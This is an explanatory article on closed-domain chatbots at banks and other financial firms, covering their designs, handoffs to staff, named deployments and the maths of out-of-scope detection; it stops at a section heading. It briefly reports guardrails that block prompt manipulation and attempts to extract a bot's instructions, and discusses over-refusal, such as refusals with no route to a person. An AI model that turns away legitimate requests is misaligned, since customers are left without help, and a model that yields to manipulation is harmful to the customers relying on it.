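# Closed-domain chatbots in financial services: how they are deployed, when they hand over to people, and the risks to customers

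## What a closed-domain chatbot is and how it handles one enquiry

A closed-domain chatbot is a conversational program that handles only a defined set of subjects or tasks, such as one bank's accounts and cards. Banks, brokers, insurers and payment firms run these programs in their apps and on their websites, for customers who would otherwise telephone or visit a branch. According to *Towards a Human-like Open-Domain Chatbot* (Adiwardana, Luong and colleagues, 2020), closed-domain chatbots respond to keywords or recognised requests to complete specific tasks, while open-domain chatbots can converse on any topic. ChatGPT is the best-known open-domain example.

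The firm decides which questions its chatbot may handle, and this limit often has little to do with the underlying technology. Many newer bots run on a large language model (LLM), which has learned from large amounts of text to compose its own replies instead of selecting prepared ones. The same LLM could discuss football or French grammar, but a bank instructs it to keep to the bank's business and usually adds other software to enforce those instructions. Questions that the firm permits the bot to handle are called in-domain, and all others are out-of-domain.

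Open-domain chatbots and task chatbots differ most in how they handle unexpected questions. Yu, Chen and Zaidi (2020), in *AVA*, described a bot at the investment company Vanguard that helped telephone staff look up answers during client calls. They observed that an open-domain bot can respond to an unknown question by asking one of its own and returning to a topic it can handle, which may amuse the user but doesn't solve their problem. They thought a task bot should promptly end an out-of-scope conversation and pass it to a person.

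### Two limits, and the rule of referral

"Out-of-domain" covers two limits that are easy to confuse: coverage and authority. If a customer asks her bank's card bot how to declare rental income on her tax return, the question is outside the bot's coverage because the bank has prepared nothing on the subject. Asking which of the bank's funds to buy goes beyond the bot's authority. It may have access to a page on every fund, but it is not allowed to choose one for her.

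A filter that checks only the topic will catch the tax question but miss the fund question, because permitted and forbidden replies about funds use much the same words. Reuters' *Lloyds pilots AI investment guidance tool as UK regulator studies impact* (2026) described a tool designed around this distinction. It offers generic investment "guidance" but not "advice", which the law defines more strictly and which firms must tailor to the individual.

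Yu and colleagues encountered both limits when they assembled training data. Their set of questions for escalation included "What is a hippopotamus?", which was outside the bot's coverage, and a question about getting into an account with only one security question. The bot covered account access, but a person had to gather more facts before anyone could answer that question.

The bot is usually designed to refer out-of-domain enquiries to staff, for two reasons. First, it is less reliable outside its domain, where the firm has no approved answers, no documents to check replies against, and probably no test results. Second, some matters need human judgement or authority, such as waiving a fee or taking responsibility for a recommendation. Better models somewhat weaken the first reason but have much less effect on the second. A current LLM can answer many ordinary tax questions well, even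 if the bank has no way to vouch for its answers.

A refusal with no route to a person does not satisfy the rule. *OffTopicEval* (Lei, Gumma and colleagues, 2025), which tests whether LLMs keep to an assigned role, includes an example in its instructions for an invented bank assistant, BankHelper. The instructions contain both limits, forbidding talk of politics as well as advice on loans and investments. The bot must redirect disputes and loan applications to customer service, but for anything else outside its scope it must apologise and list the subjects it can help with. This reply gives no telephone number and does not offer a human agent, meaning a member of staff who serves customers. It keeps the bot within its domain but leaves the customer without an answer. She may then rephrase the question and receive the same apology, a pattern that the US Consumer Financial Protection Bureau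 (CFPB) called a "doom loop" in *Chatbots in consumer finance* (2023).

### Four designs

Firms have built these bots in four main ways. The older designs are still in use alongside the newer ones, and a single bank may run several at once.

With the earliest bots, the customer picks from a menu or types a keyword that triggers a preset reply. When these bots fail, it is usually because they miss what the customer means. Someone who writes "there's something odd on my statement" may be reporting fraud, but a bot that reacts only to "fraud" or "dispute" will show her the main menu again, though she can at least see that it has failed.

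Intent classifiers came next. An intent is a category of customer request, such as "replace a lost card", for which the firm has a prepared answer or workflow. Staff collect examples of how customers phrase each request, and the software learns from them to assign a new message to the most probable intent. The bot then sends a curated answer, a reply that staff wrote and approved in advance. Bank of America's assistant Erica works this way, according to American Banker's *How Bank of America's Erica does the work of 11,000 people*.

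A classifier copes with far more variety in wording than a keyword bot, but it can also miscategorise messages that a keyword bot would leave unanswered. A keyword bot has nothing to send when it finds no keyword, whereas a plain classifier always has a most probable category, even for a message that belongs in none of them. Larson, Mahendran and colleagues pointed out in *An Evaluation Dataset for Intent Classification and Out-of-Scope Prediction* that existing collections of training examples had a label for every message, so a model could treat every query as matching a supported intent. They built a collection that included queries matching none.

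Errors between similar intents also matter. In Banking77, the set of banking examples published in *Efficient Intent Detection with Dual Sentence Encoders* (Casanueva, Temčinas and colleagues, 2020), one customer wants help finding a lost card and another has found her lost card and asks whether it still works. The important words are nearly the same, but a bot that cancels the card in both cases helps only the first customer. When a bot picks the wrong intent, its reply may be well written, approved and accurate but still not answer the customer's question. Casanueva and colleagues call a wrong intent the first point of failure of any conversational system.

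In the third design, called retrieval-augmented generation, software finds relevant passages in the firm's own documents and an LLM writes an answer from them. *Banking Done Right* (Chua, Tan and colleagues, 2025) describes how Ryt Bank, a Malaysian digital bank, does this. Suppose a customer has asked about saving favourite payees and then types "How many can I save?" An LLM first rewrites this as a complete question that mentions the payees. A second model turns the question into a vector, a list of numbers that is similar for texts with similar meanings. The software finds the bank's help texts with the closest vectors, and a scoring model ranks them by relevance. The LLM then writes a reply using the question and the highest-ranked passages.

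Using an LLM introduces the risk of hallucination, a statement by the LLM that is false or that its sources do not support. For example, an LLM can invent a fee and state it in the same tone as the correct sentences around it. This cannot happen with a curated answer, which staff wrote in advance, although that answer may be out of date or reach the wrong customer. Retrieval can also mislead the customer if the search returns last year's price list and the LLM reports it accurately.

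The newest design is the AI agent, an LLM with access to the firm's systems, which can carry out a task as well as talk about it. Bloomberg's *Lloyds Tasks 7,000 Staffers With Testing Out AI Assistant* (2025) gave the example of a user chatting about a payment while the software breaks the request down, plans the steps and executes the transaction. This overlaps with the older designs, because an intent can also start a workflow that moves money. But staff set each step of a fixed workflow in advance, while an AI agent has more freedom to choose the steps and fill in the details. It can therefore make a new kind of error, which is to take the wrong action. A transfer to the wrong person may be hard to recover, whereas the bank can correct a false statement in the next message.

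### One customer, five steps

Helen, an invented customer, tells the chatbot in her bank's app that she doesn't recognise a card payment. A few minutes later she asks whether she should move her savings. Each enquiry goes through five steps: identification, a scope decision, an answer or action, a check and, where necessary, a handoff from the bot to a human agent.

**Identification.** Helen has already logged in to the app, so the bot can work with her own transactions. On the bank's public website, it could only tell her how disputes work in general. *Route Before Response* (Cao, Mao and colleagues, 2026) proposes a system for financial customer service in which the LLM receives the customer's message and the earlier conversation, but not the record of whether she has proved her identity or what she is permitted to do. The LLM suggests a service and ordinary code checks the record, so the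 same message can lead to a completed operation for one customer and a rejection for another. A persuasive message cannot make the LLM grant a permission, because the LLM has no power to grant one.

The system must now decide whether the bot covers the enquiry and whether it is allowed to deal with it. Helen's card payment is clearly covered, because Banking77 has an intent for this exact complaint. *A Pointer Network-based Approach for Joint Extraction and Detection* (2024) merged that intent into a general "card problem" group, alongside blocked PINs and cards swallowed by cash machines, for an experiment with broader categories. A bank would need to keep this intent separate, because Helen may need her card stopped within minutes.

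Her savings question is much harder. "Move my savings" could be an instruction to transfer money, a request for current interest rates, or a request for advice, and the bot may be allowed to handle only the first two. *Distinguish Sense from Nonsense* (2023) noted that out-of-scope questions are often harder to detect when they overlap with the bot's own subject than when they come from another field.

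When deciding what to do with a request, the system of Cao and colleagues can send it to a service, ask a clarifying question, defer it, hand it off or reject it. If Helen has two similar payments on her statement and the software cannot tell which she means, it asks her. When the rules block the most likely reading of a request, the software may not quietly fall back on the second most likely. If Helen wants advice about her savings and the bot may not give it, it should not start a transfer just because "move" could also have meant that.

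**Answer or action.** For the card payment, a menu bot would link to a page about disputes and a classifier would send the curated answer. A bot with retrieval could explain the bank's procedure in answer to Helen's exact question, and an AI agent might freeze the card. All of them would do better to ask her about the payment first, because somebody may have stolen her card details or tricked her into paying, or she may have bought something from a shop that trades under another name.

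Atreya, Wagner and colleagues built an LLM system for this sorting task at the British bank NatWest (*Helping Customers in Distress*, 2026). It asks follow-up questions, summarises the facts and classifies the case as fraud, scam, dispute or inconclusive, so that the right specialist team receives it. The enquiry is in the bot's domain because the bot can take the report. Staff still investigate the case, so an in-domain enquiry can also end with a person.

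The bot can list the bank's savings rates for Helen and explain that a fixed-term account restricts withdrawals, but it cannot advise her to open one.

**Check.** A guardrail is a separate check on a customer's message or a bot's reply that can block, change or redirect it. Some checks therefore happen before the bot answers, despite this step's place in the list. NatWest's input guardrails screen out attempts at manipulation, questions about internal processes and messages in languages other than English. Its output guardrails look for faults such as hallucinations. Blocking a message is a form of refusal, so the rule of referral ought to apply. For example, a customer who reports fraud in Polish still needs somebody to deal with it.

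Actions need a further check, and the customer can do part of it. Ryt Bank's software shows the customer a summary of a payment, which she must approve, decline or edit before the software executes it. This is a good defence against a wrong amount or recipient, but Helen could not spot a wrong explanation of the bank's refund rules, because she does not already know them.

**Handoff.** NatWest's system has a separate LLM component that checks whether the automated chat should stop, for instance because the customer wants to end it or shows signs of vulnerability. If so, it directs the customer to another channel, such as a direct telephone line to a specialist team. If the human agent receives the record of the conversation, they can see which payment Helen means and what she has already answered. Otherwise, she has to start again.

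Helen's two questions would normally go to different people, the payment to a fraud team and the savings to an adviser, and only the payment is obviously urgent. But a human agent who saw both might be concerned by their order, because fraudsters who pose as bank staff often warn people about a suspicious payment and then tell them to move their savings to a "safe account". Before discussing interest rates, the agent would want to ask Helen whether anyone had phoned her.

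## What banks and other financial firms have deployed

Many customers who use their bank's chatbot still receive answers that staff wrote in advance. Firms have been adding LLMs, but often in systems customers don't see, or in one narrow feature of a bot that otherwise works as before. One product name can therefore cover several designs. Almost all the usage figures come from the firms themselves, which count different things and rarely explain their methods.

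### Curated answers: Erica

Bank of America built Erica because customers kept telephoning about things they could already do in its app. Hari Gopalkrishnan, the bank's chief technology and information officer, told American Banker that when staff asked customers why they had called to order a chequebook or query a transaction, the customers usually said the function was too hard to find on a five-inch screen. The bank wanted to let people ask for it in plain English. It started with open-source language software, hired linguists to work with its developers, and put legal and compliance staff on the team. Erica launched in 2018 and now matches messages to more than 700 intents.

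Erica can use one of those intents to prepare a payment without an LLM. A customer types that she wants to send Jorge $20 from her checking account for last week's lunch. Erica treats this as a request to use Zelle, a network for transfers between people with American bank accounts. It finds Jorge among her contacts, fills in his details and the amount, writes "Lunch last week" in the memo field and shows her the result to confirm.

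About 40% of the time, according to American Banker, a customer starts using Erica by typing a question, then picks the closest match from a list of common questions. Because the customer makes the final choice of intent, this should prevent some confusion between similar intents, as long as she reads the list. If nothing fits, Erica suggests related topics or offers a live chat, a telephone call or an appointment.

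The other 60% of the time, customers go to Erica's home page, which shows notices about their money. Gopalkrishnan learned there that a gym had charged him three times for his son's membership. Erica also lists a customer's subscriptions every month but cannot cancel them. It provides information about the merchant, and the customer has to contact them.

Bank of America's *BofA AI and Digital Innovations Fuel 30 Billion Client Interactions* (2026) reported that 20.6 million people used Erica nearly 700 million times in 2025. That is about 1.9 million interactions a day, close to the two million that the bank's executives quote. In many of these, the customer probably just glanced at a notice and didn't ask a question. American Banker gives a figure of 42 million consumers, about twice the bank's figure for 2025, which may include everyone who has ever tried Erica. The executives told investors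 that Erica does the work of 11,000 people. Any such estimate depends on how many interactions would otherwise have been phone calls, and few customers would have called to check whether their spending had gone up.

It is harder to tell whether the customer version now uses an LLM, because Bank of America rebuilt the platform beneath it in 2025. According to *Inside Bank of America's 'build once' AI strategy* (Lazzaro, 2026), when generative AI arrived, the bank let its divisions try about 15 projects without using the Erica platform. Gopalkrishnan concluded that the teams were repeating one another's work, so the bank built a second version of the platform for them to share. Engineers can add new models to it without setting up the security, guardrails and data connections each time.

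The customer version of Erica most likely still selects its answers, even though the rebuilt platform can run an LLM. Lazzaro did not report that Bank of America had given customers access to one. In January 2026, after the rebuild, American Banker still described Erica as a system of curated answers, and Gopalkrishnan still argued that an LLM would be "overkill" for short banking requests. The generative features that the bank announced in July were for its staff.

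The bank's technical descriptions can make it unclear whether Erica writes its own answers. One of Erica's original components was BERT, an open-source language model with the same basic architecture, the Transformer, as today's LLMs. Developers generally use BERT to interpret text, such as identifying the intent of a message, rather than to write replies. Erica could therefore have used BERT for years without writing its own answers.

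### LLMs behind the human agent

Bank of America has been much more willing to give an LLM to its employees. Bank of America (2026) announced in July that it had added generative AI to EricaAssist, a tool that more than 18,000 customer service representatives use during calls. The new features summarise why the customer is calling, gather relevant information and recommend next steps based on the employee's role and the customer's relationship with the bank. The guidance appears in under three seconds, according to the bank, and the employee decides what to tell the customer.

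Vanguard's bot for telephone staff, described earlier, was used in a similar way. This arrangement lets a bank use generated text without sending it directly to customers, but the benefit of having an employee in between depends on how often the employee checks the text. An experienced employee may notice that a suggested fee is wrong, which the customer probably would not. But employees have to notice the error while listening to the caller, and a new employee may know little more about the fee than the caller does.

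Bank of America says that EricaAssist cuts the average call by nearly a minute, but does not say how much of this comes from the new generative features. Some of the reduction may predate those features, because American Banker reported that the tool already showed staff the reason for a call and collected information from several systems before July. Shorter calls are good for customers whose problems are solved, but the bank did not publish how often that happens.

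The same platform supports a version for brokers, Ask Merrill. Representatives at Merrill Lynch, Bank of America's brokerage and wealth management business, use it to look up procedures and the status of clients' transactions. About 23,000 of them use it each month, and it holds about 10,000 answers from content writers and the bank's policies. If a client asks about a wire transfer, the representative can enter the question with the account number and receive the transfer's current status.

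Here too the bank has been testing generative AI on the written answers. The procedure for a dead client's account takes up six pages of slides, but an LLM can produce a short answer to the representative's question. Staff still review and approve the content. This is close to a curated answer drafted by an LLM, and it avoids the main risk of generated text as long as the reviewers check the summary against the six pages.

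NatWest uses generative AI to write call summaries and simplify complaint responses. NatWest Group (2026) reported that this had saved its retail bank more than 70,000 hours. At about 1,700 working hours a year, that equals a year's work for roughly 40 full-time employees, a small share of the group's staff of about 60,000.

### Finding the right screen

A bank can also use language software to direct customers to the right page. Fifth Third, the ninth-largest bank in the United States, launched such a feature in June 2026. When a customer types "replace card" or "closest branch" into the app, the software takes them to a screen where they can complete the task, to the bank's chatbot, Jeanie, or to a human agent. Customers can therefore reach a person without first trying and failing to get help from the chatbot.

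Navigation errors usually do little harm, because a customer who wants a new card and lands on the branch finder can see at once that the app has misunderstood her. It would be worse if she typed "replace card" because a thief was using the old one, and the app took her to a routine order form. Fifth Third says that the feature uses "advanced language understanding models", which could include an LLM, but its announcement describes software that interprets a request and chooses a destination, not software that writes the reply.

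The bank expected every customer to have the feature by the end of June. Its app has more than 2.4 million monthly users who could try the feature, but that figure doesn't measure how many have done so.

Jeanie, Fifth Third's chatbot, covers more than 150 banking needs. In August 2026 the bank reported that Jeanie's accuracy at recognising intents had risen from about 20% to about 90% since its launch, and its containment rate from 3% to 42%. The containment rate is the share of bot conversations that end without reaching a human agent, whether or not the bot solved the problem.

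If these two figures describe the same kind of conversation, Jeanie correctly identifies most requests, but more than half of its conversations still reach a person. It might recognise that a customer wants to dispute a charge but be unable to settle the dispute. Better language software would do little for that customer, who needs the bank to give the bot more functions or provide enough staff. Fifth Third plans to let future AI agents handle disputes, account opening and financial advice, but it did not present these as part of the June launch.

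### LLM assistants for customers

American Banker reported in January 2026 that US banks were not yet offering LLM assistants to customers because of the risk of errors. Launches since then at Bank of America and Fifth Third do not clearly change this, because Bank of America's new generative features are used by staff and Fifth Third announced improved search. In Britain, two large banks have begun to let customers question an AI system directly, and both started with questions about spending.

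Lloyds Banking Group announced the more ambitious product, an AI-powered financial assistant. Jones (2025), in *Lloyds Banking Group launches AI-powered financial assistant*, reported in November that it would help customers with spending, savings and investments, and later with mortgages. In the announcement, which FinTech Intel also carried, Lloyds promised financial coaching at any hour and referral to human experts when needed. Lloyds assigned 7,000 employees to test the assistant first, according to Bloomberg, and planned to release it to customers in 2026 and add features gradually. Financial IT's *Lloyds Banking Group Expects Over £100 Million in Value from Next-Generation AI* (2026) listed the full customer rollout as a major milestone for the year.

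The 21 million customers often mentioned in reports of the launch are the people who use the group's mobile apps, and so the assistant's intended audience. The figure does not measure how many have used the assistant.

The feature Lloyds describes to its customers is much narrower than the one announced. Customers can choose a suggested question about their money or ask their own, according to Lloyds Bank's help page *Explore your spending*. They might check their average weekly spending on groceries or coffee and look for places to save. This is probably the first part of the promised assistant. It does not include the payments by chat that Bloomberg described, and Lloyds does not say how many people use it.

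The suggested questions also show customers what the feature can do before they ask for something it can't. If a bot offers only an empty text box, customers learn its limits when it refuses a request.

Lloyds also still runs older assistants. Lloyds Bank's *Meet our virtual assistant* advises first-time users to keep their question simple and says the bot will "usually" connect them to a person if it cannot help. Bank of Scotland belongs to the same group, and its *How to Contact Us* describes a version for business customers. This version covers more than 140 topics and is always available, but staff answer its chats only from 7am to 11pm on weekdays and from 9am to 5pm at weekends.

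Financial Planning Today reported in July 2026 that a version of a tool called InvestAI was already giving investment guidance in the app of Scottish Widows, Lloyds' insurance and pensions business. Lloyds intends to launch a simplified advice service based on AI before 2030. The delay between offering guidance and offering advice reflects the limit on authority described earlier.

Insurance Business' *UK's biggest financial groups are racing to deploy AI* (2026) mentioned what is apparently the same product, an AI agent that helps new customers start investing. The Scottish Widows app for workplace pensions had passed one million users after growing by 79% in a year. Lloyds did not attribute the growth to AI, and the one million figure counts users of the app, not of the AI agent.

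NatWest instead added LLMs to its existing chatbot, Cora, which is about nine years old. *Meet Cora, your AI Assistant*, from Ulster Bank, another of the group's brands, says Cora can help with more than 150 banking queries. Anyone can ask Cora how to make a payment. Customers who have logged in can also change their address, get a PIN reminder, or cancel and replace a lost card. Cora can pass them to a member of staff if necessary.

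During 2025, NatWest increased the number of "customer journeys" in Cora that use generative AI from four to 21. A journey is roughly one kind of task from beginning to end. NatWest Group's *Succeeding with customers through tech, data and AI* reports that Cora handled 12.9 million conversations with retail customers that year, but not how many involved a generative journey, so the total gives little indication of how many people have talked to an LLM.

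The part of Cora that most resembles an open conversation has far fewer users. In February 2026 NatWest Group said that 25,000 customers would have access to a new assistant within Cora by the end of March. That is about 0.2% of its 11.4 million mobile app customers. The assistant runs on models from OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, and lets customers ask about their recent spending in their own words. The bank describes Cora Spending Chat, which appears to be the same assistant, as a beta test with a select number of customers.

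Answering questions about spending is a sensible first use of a chatbot for a cautious bank, because the bank's own records contain the answers, no money moves, and customers have some idea of what the answers should be. A customer will probably check if the chatbot says she spent £900 on coffee last month. A plausible error is more dangerous, because she might plan next month's budget around it. Questions about spending can also lead to ones the chatbot isn't authorised to answer. For example, a customer might ask where she could save money, then ask what to do with the money she has saved.

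NatWest Group (2026) later reported that Cora as a whole had 7.1 million conversations in the first half of the year and completed 3.8 million of them, or about 54%, "entirely digitally". Like a containment rate, this share can include conversations that ended because the customer gave up. It also does not show whether the generative journeys did better than the older ones, a comparison that NatWest could presumably make.

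The bank plans to let customers report and resolve fraud cases through AI agents in Cora, and to experiment with spoken conversation. Fraud cases would be much harder to handle than questions about spending, because the customer may be frightened and the facts are often unclear at the start.

### Payments by conversation: Ryt Bank

Ryt Bank in Malaysia uses an LLM in its payment process. Chua and colleagues, several of whom work for the bank or for the laboratory that helped develop the system, describe its assistant, Ryt AI, as the first in the world to serve as a bank's main interface with a regulator's approval. They say that Erica, by contrast, does not initiate payments. But in American Banker's example of Jorge and the lunch, Erica also seems to do this, turning a typed request into a payment for the customer to confirm. The clearer difference is that Ryt Bank uses an LLM to work out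 what the payment should be.

The chatbot has four components, which handle guardrails, intents, payments and general questions. All four use the same LLM, ILMU, with a small add-on that adjusts it for each job. A message goes first to the guardrail component, which blocks messages such as attempts to extract the system's instructions or requests for other people's data. The intent component then assigns the message to one of six categories: payments, past transactions, account details, spending insights, general questions about the bank, and casual chat. If the meaning is unclear, it asks the customer to clarify.

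For a payment, the LLM has to find five details in what she has written:

- the recipient's name
- the recipient's bank
- an account number or other identifier, such as a telephone number
- the amount
- a reference

Another check looks for impossible values, such as a transfer of zero or a bank that does not exist. If a detail is missing, the assistant asks for it. The bank's systems then check the transfer against the customer's balance, her transaction limits and anti-money-laundering rules. The assistant handles one transfer at a time, so a customer who asks for two must say which she wants first.

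The customer sees the payment summary described earlier only after that. Under Malaysian rules, when she pays another person, she must give a second proof of identity, such as a fingerprint or password, if the transfer or her total for the day exceeds RM250 (roughly $60). When she pays a merchant, only the size of the single payment counts. Below these limits, she only has to confirm once.

The assistant can also read the details from a photograph of a bill or a screenshot of a chat. This saves typing, but the summary does little to protect the customer from a false invoice. If the LLM copies the fraudster's account number correctly, the customer will approve it because it matches the invoice.

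Ryt AI can answer a slightly wider range of questions than its payment rules suggest. For general questions, its instructions forbid it to speculate or go beyond the bank's help texts, and tell it to suggest the app or the help centre when it is unsure. But the same list also allows it to answer general banking and financial questions from common financial knowledge, so a customer who asks how compound interest works may get an answer that is not in the bank's help texts. It politely refuses questions outside finance. Customers can reach a person through the help centre, but they have to contact it themselves.

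Chua and colleagues reported more than 50,000 users and about 80,000 transactions a month. With fewer than two transactions per user, most customers were probably not yet using the assistant for all their everyday payments. The bank recorded hallucinations in fewer than 1.5% of cases, mainly in answers to general questions. It tolerates up to 2% for such answers and 0.5% for payments. By contrast, Gopalkrishnan rejected an error rate of 2% when he explained why Erica had no LLM.

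Bank of America also had an existing service to protect, with answers it had spent years preparing for tens of millions of people, while Ryt Bank built its service around an LLM from the start. Chua and colleagues say Ryt Bank could not rent a model from a provider because financial regulation required it to control the model's training data and updates. NatWest, which has a different regulator, uses OpenAI's models.

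When a session ends, Ryt AI discards the customer's messages, the details it extracted and its decisions, which leaves less private information for a thief to steal. Chua and colleagues also describe a verifiable audit trail, but they do not explain which records remain to form it. If a customer later says that she typed RM100 and the assistant prepared a payment of RM1,000, the bank would need more than a record of the payment she approved to check her claim.

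### The deployments compared

| Firm and product | Design | Permitted tasks | Route to a person | Date |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bank of America, Erica | Curated answers and fixed workflows | Account information, cards, transfers, finding functions in the app | Live chat, telephone or appointment | Launched 2018; platform rebuilt 2025 |
| Bank of America, EricaAssist | LLM behind the human agent | Call summaries, guidance and next steps for staff | The customer is already speaking to one | Generative features announced July 2026 |
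| Merrill Lynch, Ask Merrill | Curated answers for staff; generated answers in testing | Procedures and transaction status | The client deals with a representative | Launched 2020 |
| Fifth Third, app interface and Jeanie | Navigation aid with a chatbot | Finding screens; more than 150 banking needs | The interface can lead straight to staff | Interface launched June 2026 |
| Lloyds, Explore your spending | AI answers about the customer's own spending | Average spending, habits and possible savings | Promised for the wider assistant | Wider assistant announced November 2025 |
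| Scottish Widows, InvestAI | AI agent | Investment guidance | Not specified | In use by July 2026 |
| NatWest, Cora | Established chatbot with 21 generative journeys | Everyday queries, personal details, lost cards | Can pass the customer to a colleague | About nine years old; 21 journeys by end of 2025 |
| NatWest, Cora Spending Chat | LLM assistant in beta | Questions about recent spending | Not specified for this feature | 25,000 customers planned by March 2026 |
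| Ryt Bank, Ryt AI | AI agent with customer confirmation | Transfers, bills, account information, general questions | Suggests contacting the help centre | In use by 2025 |

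## Deciding whether a question is within the bot's domain

A chatbot can misjudge whether a question is within its domain in two ways. Over-refusal means turning away a question it could have handled, so the customer waits for a person or gives up. Over-answering means replying to a question it should have referred, so the customer may act on something the bank never approved. Either mistake is easy to reduce by making more of the other (a bot that refuses every question never over-answers), so a useful test has to count both.

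### From scores to a decision

An intent classifier uses probabilities to decide whether a question is within the bot's domain. *Are Pre-trained Transformers Robust in Intent Classification?* (Zhang, Hashimoto and colleagues, 2021) describes a simple version of the method. A language model such as BERT turns the customer's message into a vector, from which the classifier calculates a score for each intent. The softmax function then converts the scores into probabilities by raising e (about 2.718) to the power of each score and dividing each result by the total of the results, so that the probabilities add up to one.

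Suppose a bot has three intents, and Helen's message about her card payment scores 4 for "unrecognised payment", 2 for "lost card" and 1 for "cancel a payment". Raising e to these powers gives about 54.6, 7.4 and 2.7. Dividing each by their total, 64.7, gives probabilities of 0.84, 0.11 and 0.04. The bot compares the highest probability with a threshold. It answers Helen if the threshold is 0.8, but has to do something else if it is 0.9.

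When a bot is unsure what a customer means, it could refer her to a person or ask her to clarify. *Conformal Intent Classification and Clarification for Fast and Accurate Intent Recognition* (den Hengst, Altmeyer and colleagues, 2024), written partly by employees of the Dutch bank ING, proposes a way to choose. The method starts with messages whose correct intents are already known, and records the probability that the classifier gave to the correct intent for each message. Suppose this probability was at least 0.08 for 95% of the messages. For each new message, the bot then lists every intent with a probability of at least 0.08, and about 95% of these lists should contain the correct intent.

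Helen's list would have two intents, so the bot would ask whether she doesn't recognise the payment or has lost her card. If the list had only one intent, the bot would answer. If the list were too long for a sensible question, the bot would ask her to rephrase or hand her over to a person. Den Hengst and colleagues advise a limit of seven intents.

The 95% is an average over messages like the ones used to set the limit, so it doesn't apply to a question that belongs to no intent. If Helen asks how to declare rental income, no list can contain the right intent. A long list would at least indicate low confidence, but the classifier sometimes assigns high confidence to a wrong intent.

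### Why a classifier can be confident about an unfamiliar question

Softmax bases each intent's probability only on how its score compares with the other intents' scores. If a message scores 5, 2 and 1 on three intents, the first intent gets a probability of 0.94. A message that scores 1, −2 and −3 gets the same result, because the gaps between the scores are the same. The second message doesn't match any intent well, but the probability doesn't reflect its low scores.

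An energy score retains information about the total by which softmax divides. In its simplest form, as *Leveraging Intermediate Representations for Better Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2025) explains, energy is the negative logarithm of that total. The total is about 158.5 for the first message and 2.9 for the second, so their energies are about −5.1 and −1.1. Higher energy suggests a less familiar message, so the bot could refuse the second one despite its softmax probability of 0.94.

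*Energy-based Out-of-distribution Detection* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2020) compared energy and softmax scores on an image classifier. With the threshold set to accept 95% of familiar images, the share of unfamiliar images wrongly accepted was about 18 percentage points lower with energy than with softmax. *Disentangling Confidence Score Distribution for Out-of-Domain Intent Detection with Energy-Based Learning* (2022) reported a similar advantage for customer intents. Energy scores separated supported from unsupported queries better than softmax scores, which were high for both.

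Another option is to measure the distance between the message's vector and those of the training examples. This should work well for a question about French grammar, which lies far from anything a bank's customers usually ask. It is less likely to help with a question about a banking service that the bot doesn't support, because that question will lie close to ones the bot does support.

### What CLINC150 and Banking77 showed

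Two public collections of customer queries have shaped research on this problem. Larson and colleagues published the first, now known as CLINC150, in 2019. It has 22,500 queries covering 150 intents in ten domains, including banking and credit cards, and another 1,200 that match no intent. The crowd workers who wrote the queries had trouble judging what was out of scope. Only about 69% of the queries they wrote in response to out-of-scope prompts were actually out of scope.

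The main result was that the systems recognised supported questions far more reliably than unsupported ones. BERT classified 96.9% of supported queries correctly. When trained with "none of these" as a 151st intent, it detected only 40.3% of unsupported queries. Using a threshold raised this to 52.3%, with almost no loss of accuracy. The highest detection rate in any experiment was 66%, from the chatbot platform Rasa with additional out-of-scope training examples, but its accuracy on supported queries was lower, at 90.9%.

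Larson and colleagues worried less about a bot refusing questions it supports, since the customer can try again. This is reasonable if the second attempt works, but a customer who has already asked clearly may have no better way to put the question.

Casanueva and colleagues released Banking77 the following year, with 13,083 banking queries covering 77 intents. The best classifiers labeled more than 93% of queries correctly when trained on all the training data, and about 85% when trained on only ten examples per intent. But like the collections before CLINC150, Banking77 had no unsupported queries.

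Zhang and colleagues tested whether a bot could recognize banking questions it did not support by removing 27 intents, including lost cards and compromised cards, from the Banking77 training data. Trained on ten examples of each remaining intent, the language model RoBERTa detected 94% of questions from outside banking but only 79% of the unsupported banking questions. In the test with unsupported banking questions, 44% of the questions it refused were ones it should have answered.

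Researchers suspected that RoBERTa was misclassifying unsupported questions because of words they shared with supported ones, so the researchers hid those words. One customer asked what day she had to pay her water bill. Even with "pay", "bill" and other shared words hidden, RoBERTa classed this unsupported question as a request for the bill's balance, with a confidence of 0.84.

These models are now old, and Zhang and colleagues deliberately gave them few examples, so the percentages are a poor guide to how well a bank's current system performs. The finding that near misses are harder will probably hold for longer. Researchers still use both collections, as in *A Multi-cluster Boundary Learning Method for Out-of-Scope Intent Detection via MiniLM Embedding* (2026).

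### Setting the threshold from costs

Zhang and colleagues chose the threshold that maximised the sum of accuracy on supported questions and the percentage of unsupported questions caught. This gives a percentage point of each equal weight, which a bank has no reason to do. A bank can instead calculate the threshold from what each outcome costs.

Suppose that referring a customer costs £6 in staff time, a wrong answer costs £60 on average, and a right answer costs nothing. If the bot has a probability p of being right, answering has an expected cost of (1 − p) × £60. Answering is cheaper than referral when

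(1 − p) × 60 < 6, or p > 1 − 6/60 = 0.9.

If the bot's answer has a 0.95 probability of being right, answering costs £3 on average, half the £6 cost of a referral. At a probability of 0.8, answering costs £12, twice as much as a referral. Asking a clarifying question may then be better than either. If the question costs £1 in delay and irritation and raises the probability of a right answer to 0.97, the total expected cost is £2.80.

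In general, the bot should answer when p is greater than 1 minus the ratio of the cost of a referral to the cost of an error. Costlier errors therefore need a higher threshold. If a referral costs £6, the threshold is 0.99 for an error costing £600 and 0.999 for one costing £6,000. A mistake about a branch's opening hours might cost only £10, which would put the threshold at 0.4. A single threshold for every intent is likely to be too high for questions about opening hours and too low for those about a stolen card.

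The threshold also depends on whose costs the bank counts. If a wrong answer costs the customer £40 and the bank £20, a bank that ignores the customer's loss will set the threshold at 0.7 instead of 0.9.

All of this requires calibrated probabilities: when the bot gives a probability of 0.9, it should be right about 90% of the time. If it gives 0.95 but is right only 80% of the time, the bank expects to pay £3 per answer but pays £12. Over a thousand such messages, the bank would pay £6,000 more than if it had referred them all.

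A classifier that is well calibrated on supported questions can still overstate its accuracy across all messages. Suppose it correctly classifies 95% of the supported questions that it scores at 0.95, but one in ten messages with that score is about something the bot doesn't cover. It will misclassify all of those, so it is right only 85.5% of the time at that score, and the bank should refer all messages with that score to a person.

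A bank can check the bot's confidence scores against a sample of real messages, including unsupported ones, to see how often the bot is right in each score range. This is feasible for scores near 0.9 but difficult near 0.99. In a sample of 100 messages, 99% accuracy would produce one error on average and 98% would produce two, a difference too small to detect reliably. For questions where a mistake would be most serious, always referring the customer to a person may be safer than relying on a threshold the bank cannot verify.

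### Writing the scope into an LLM's instructions

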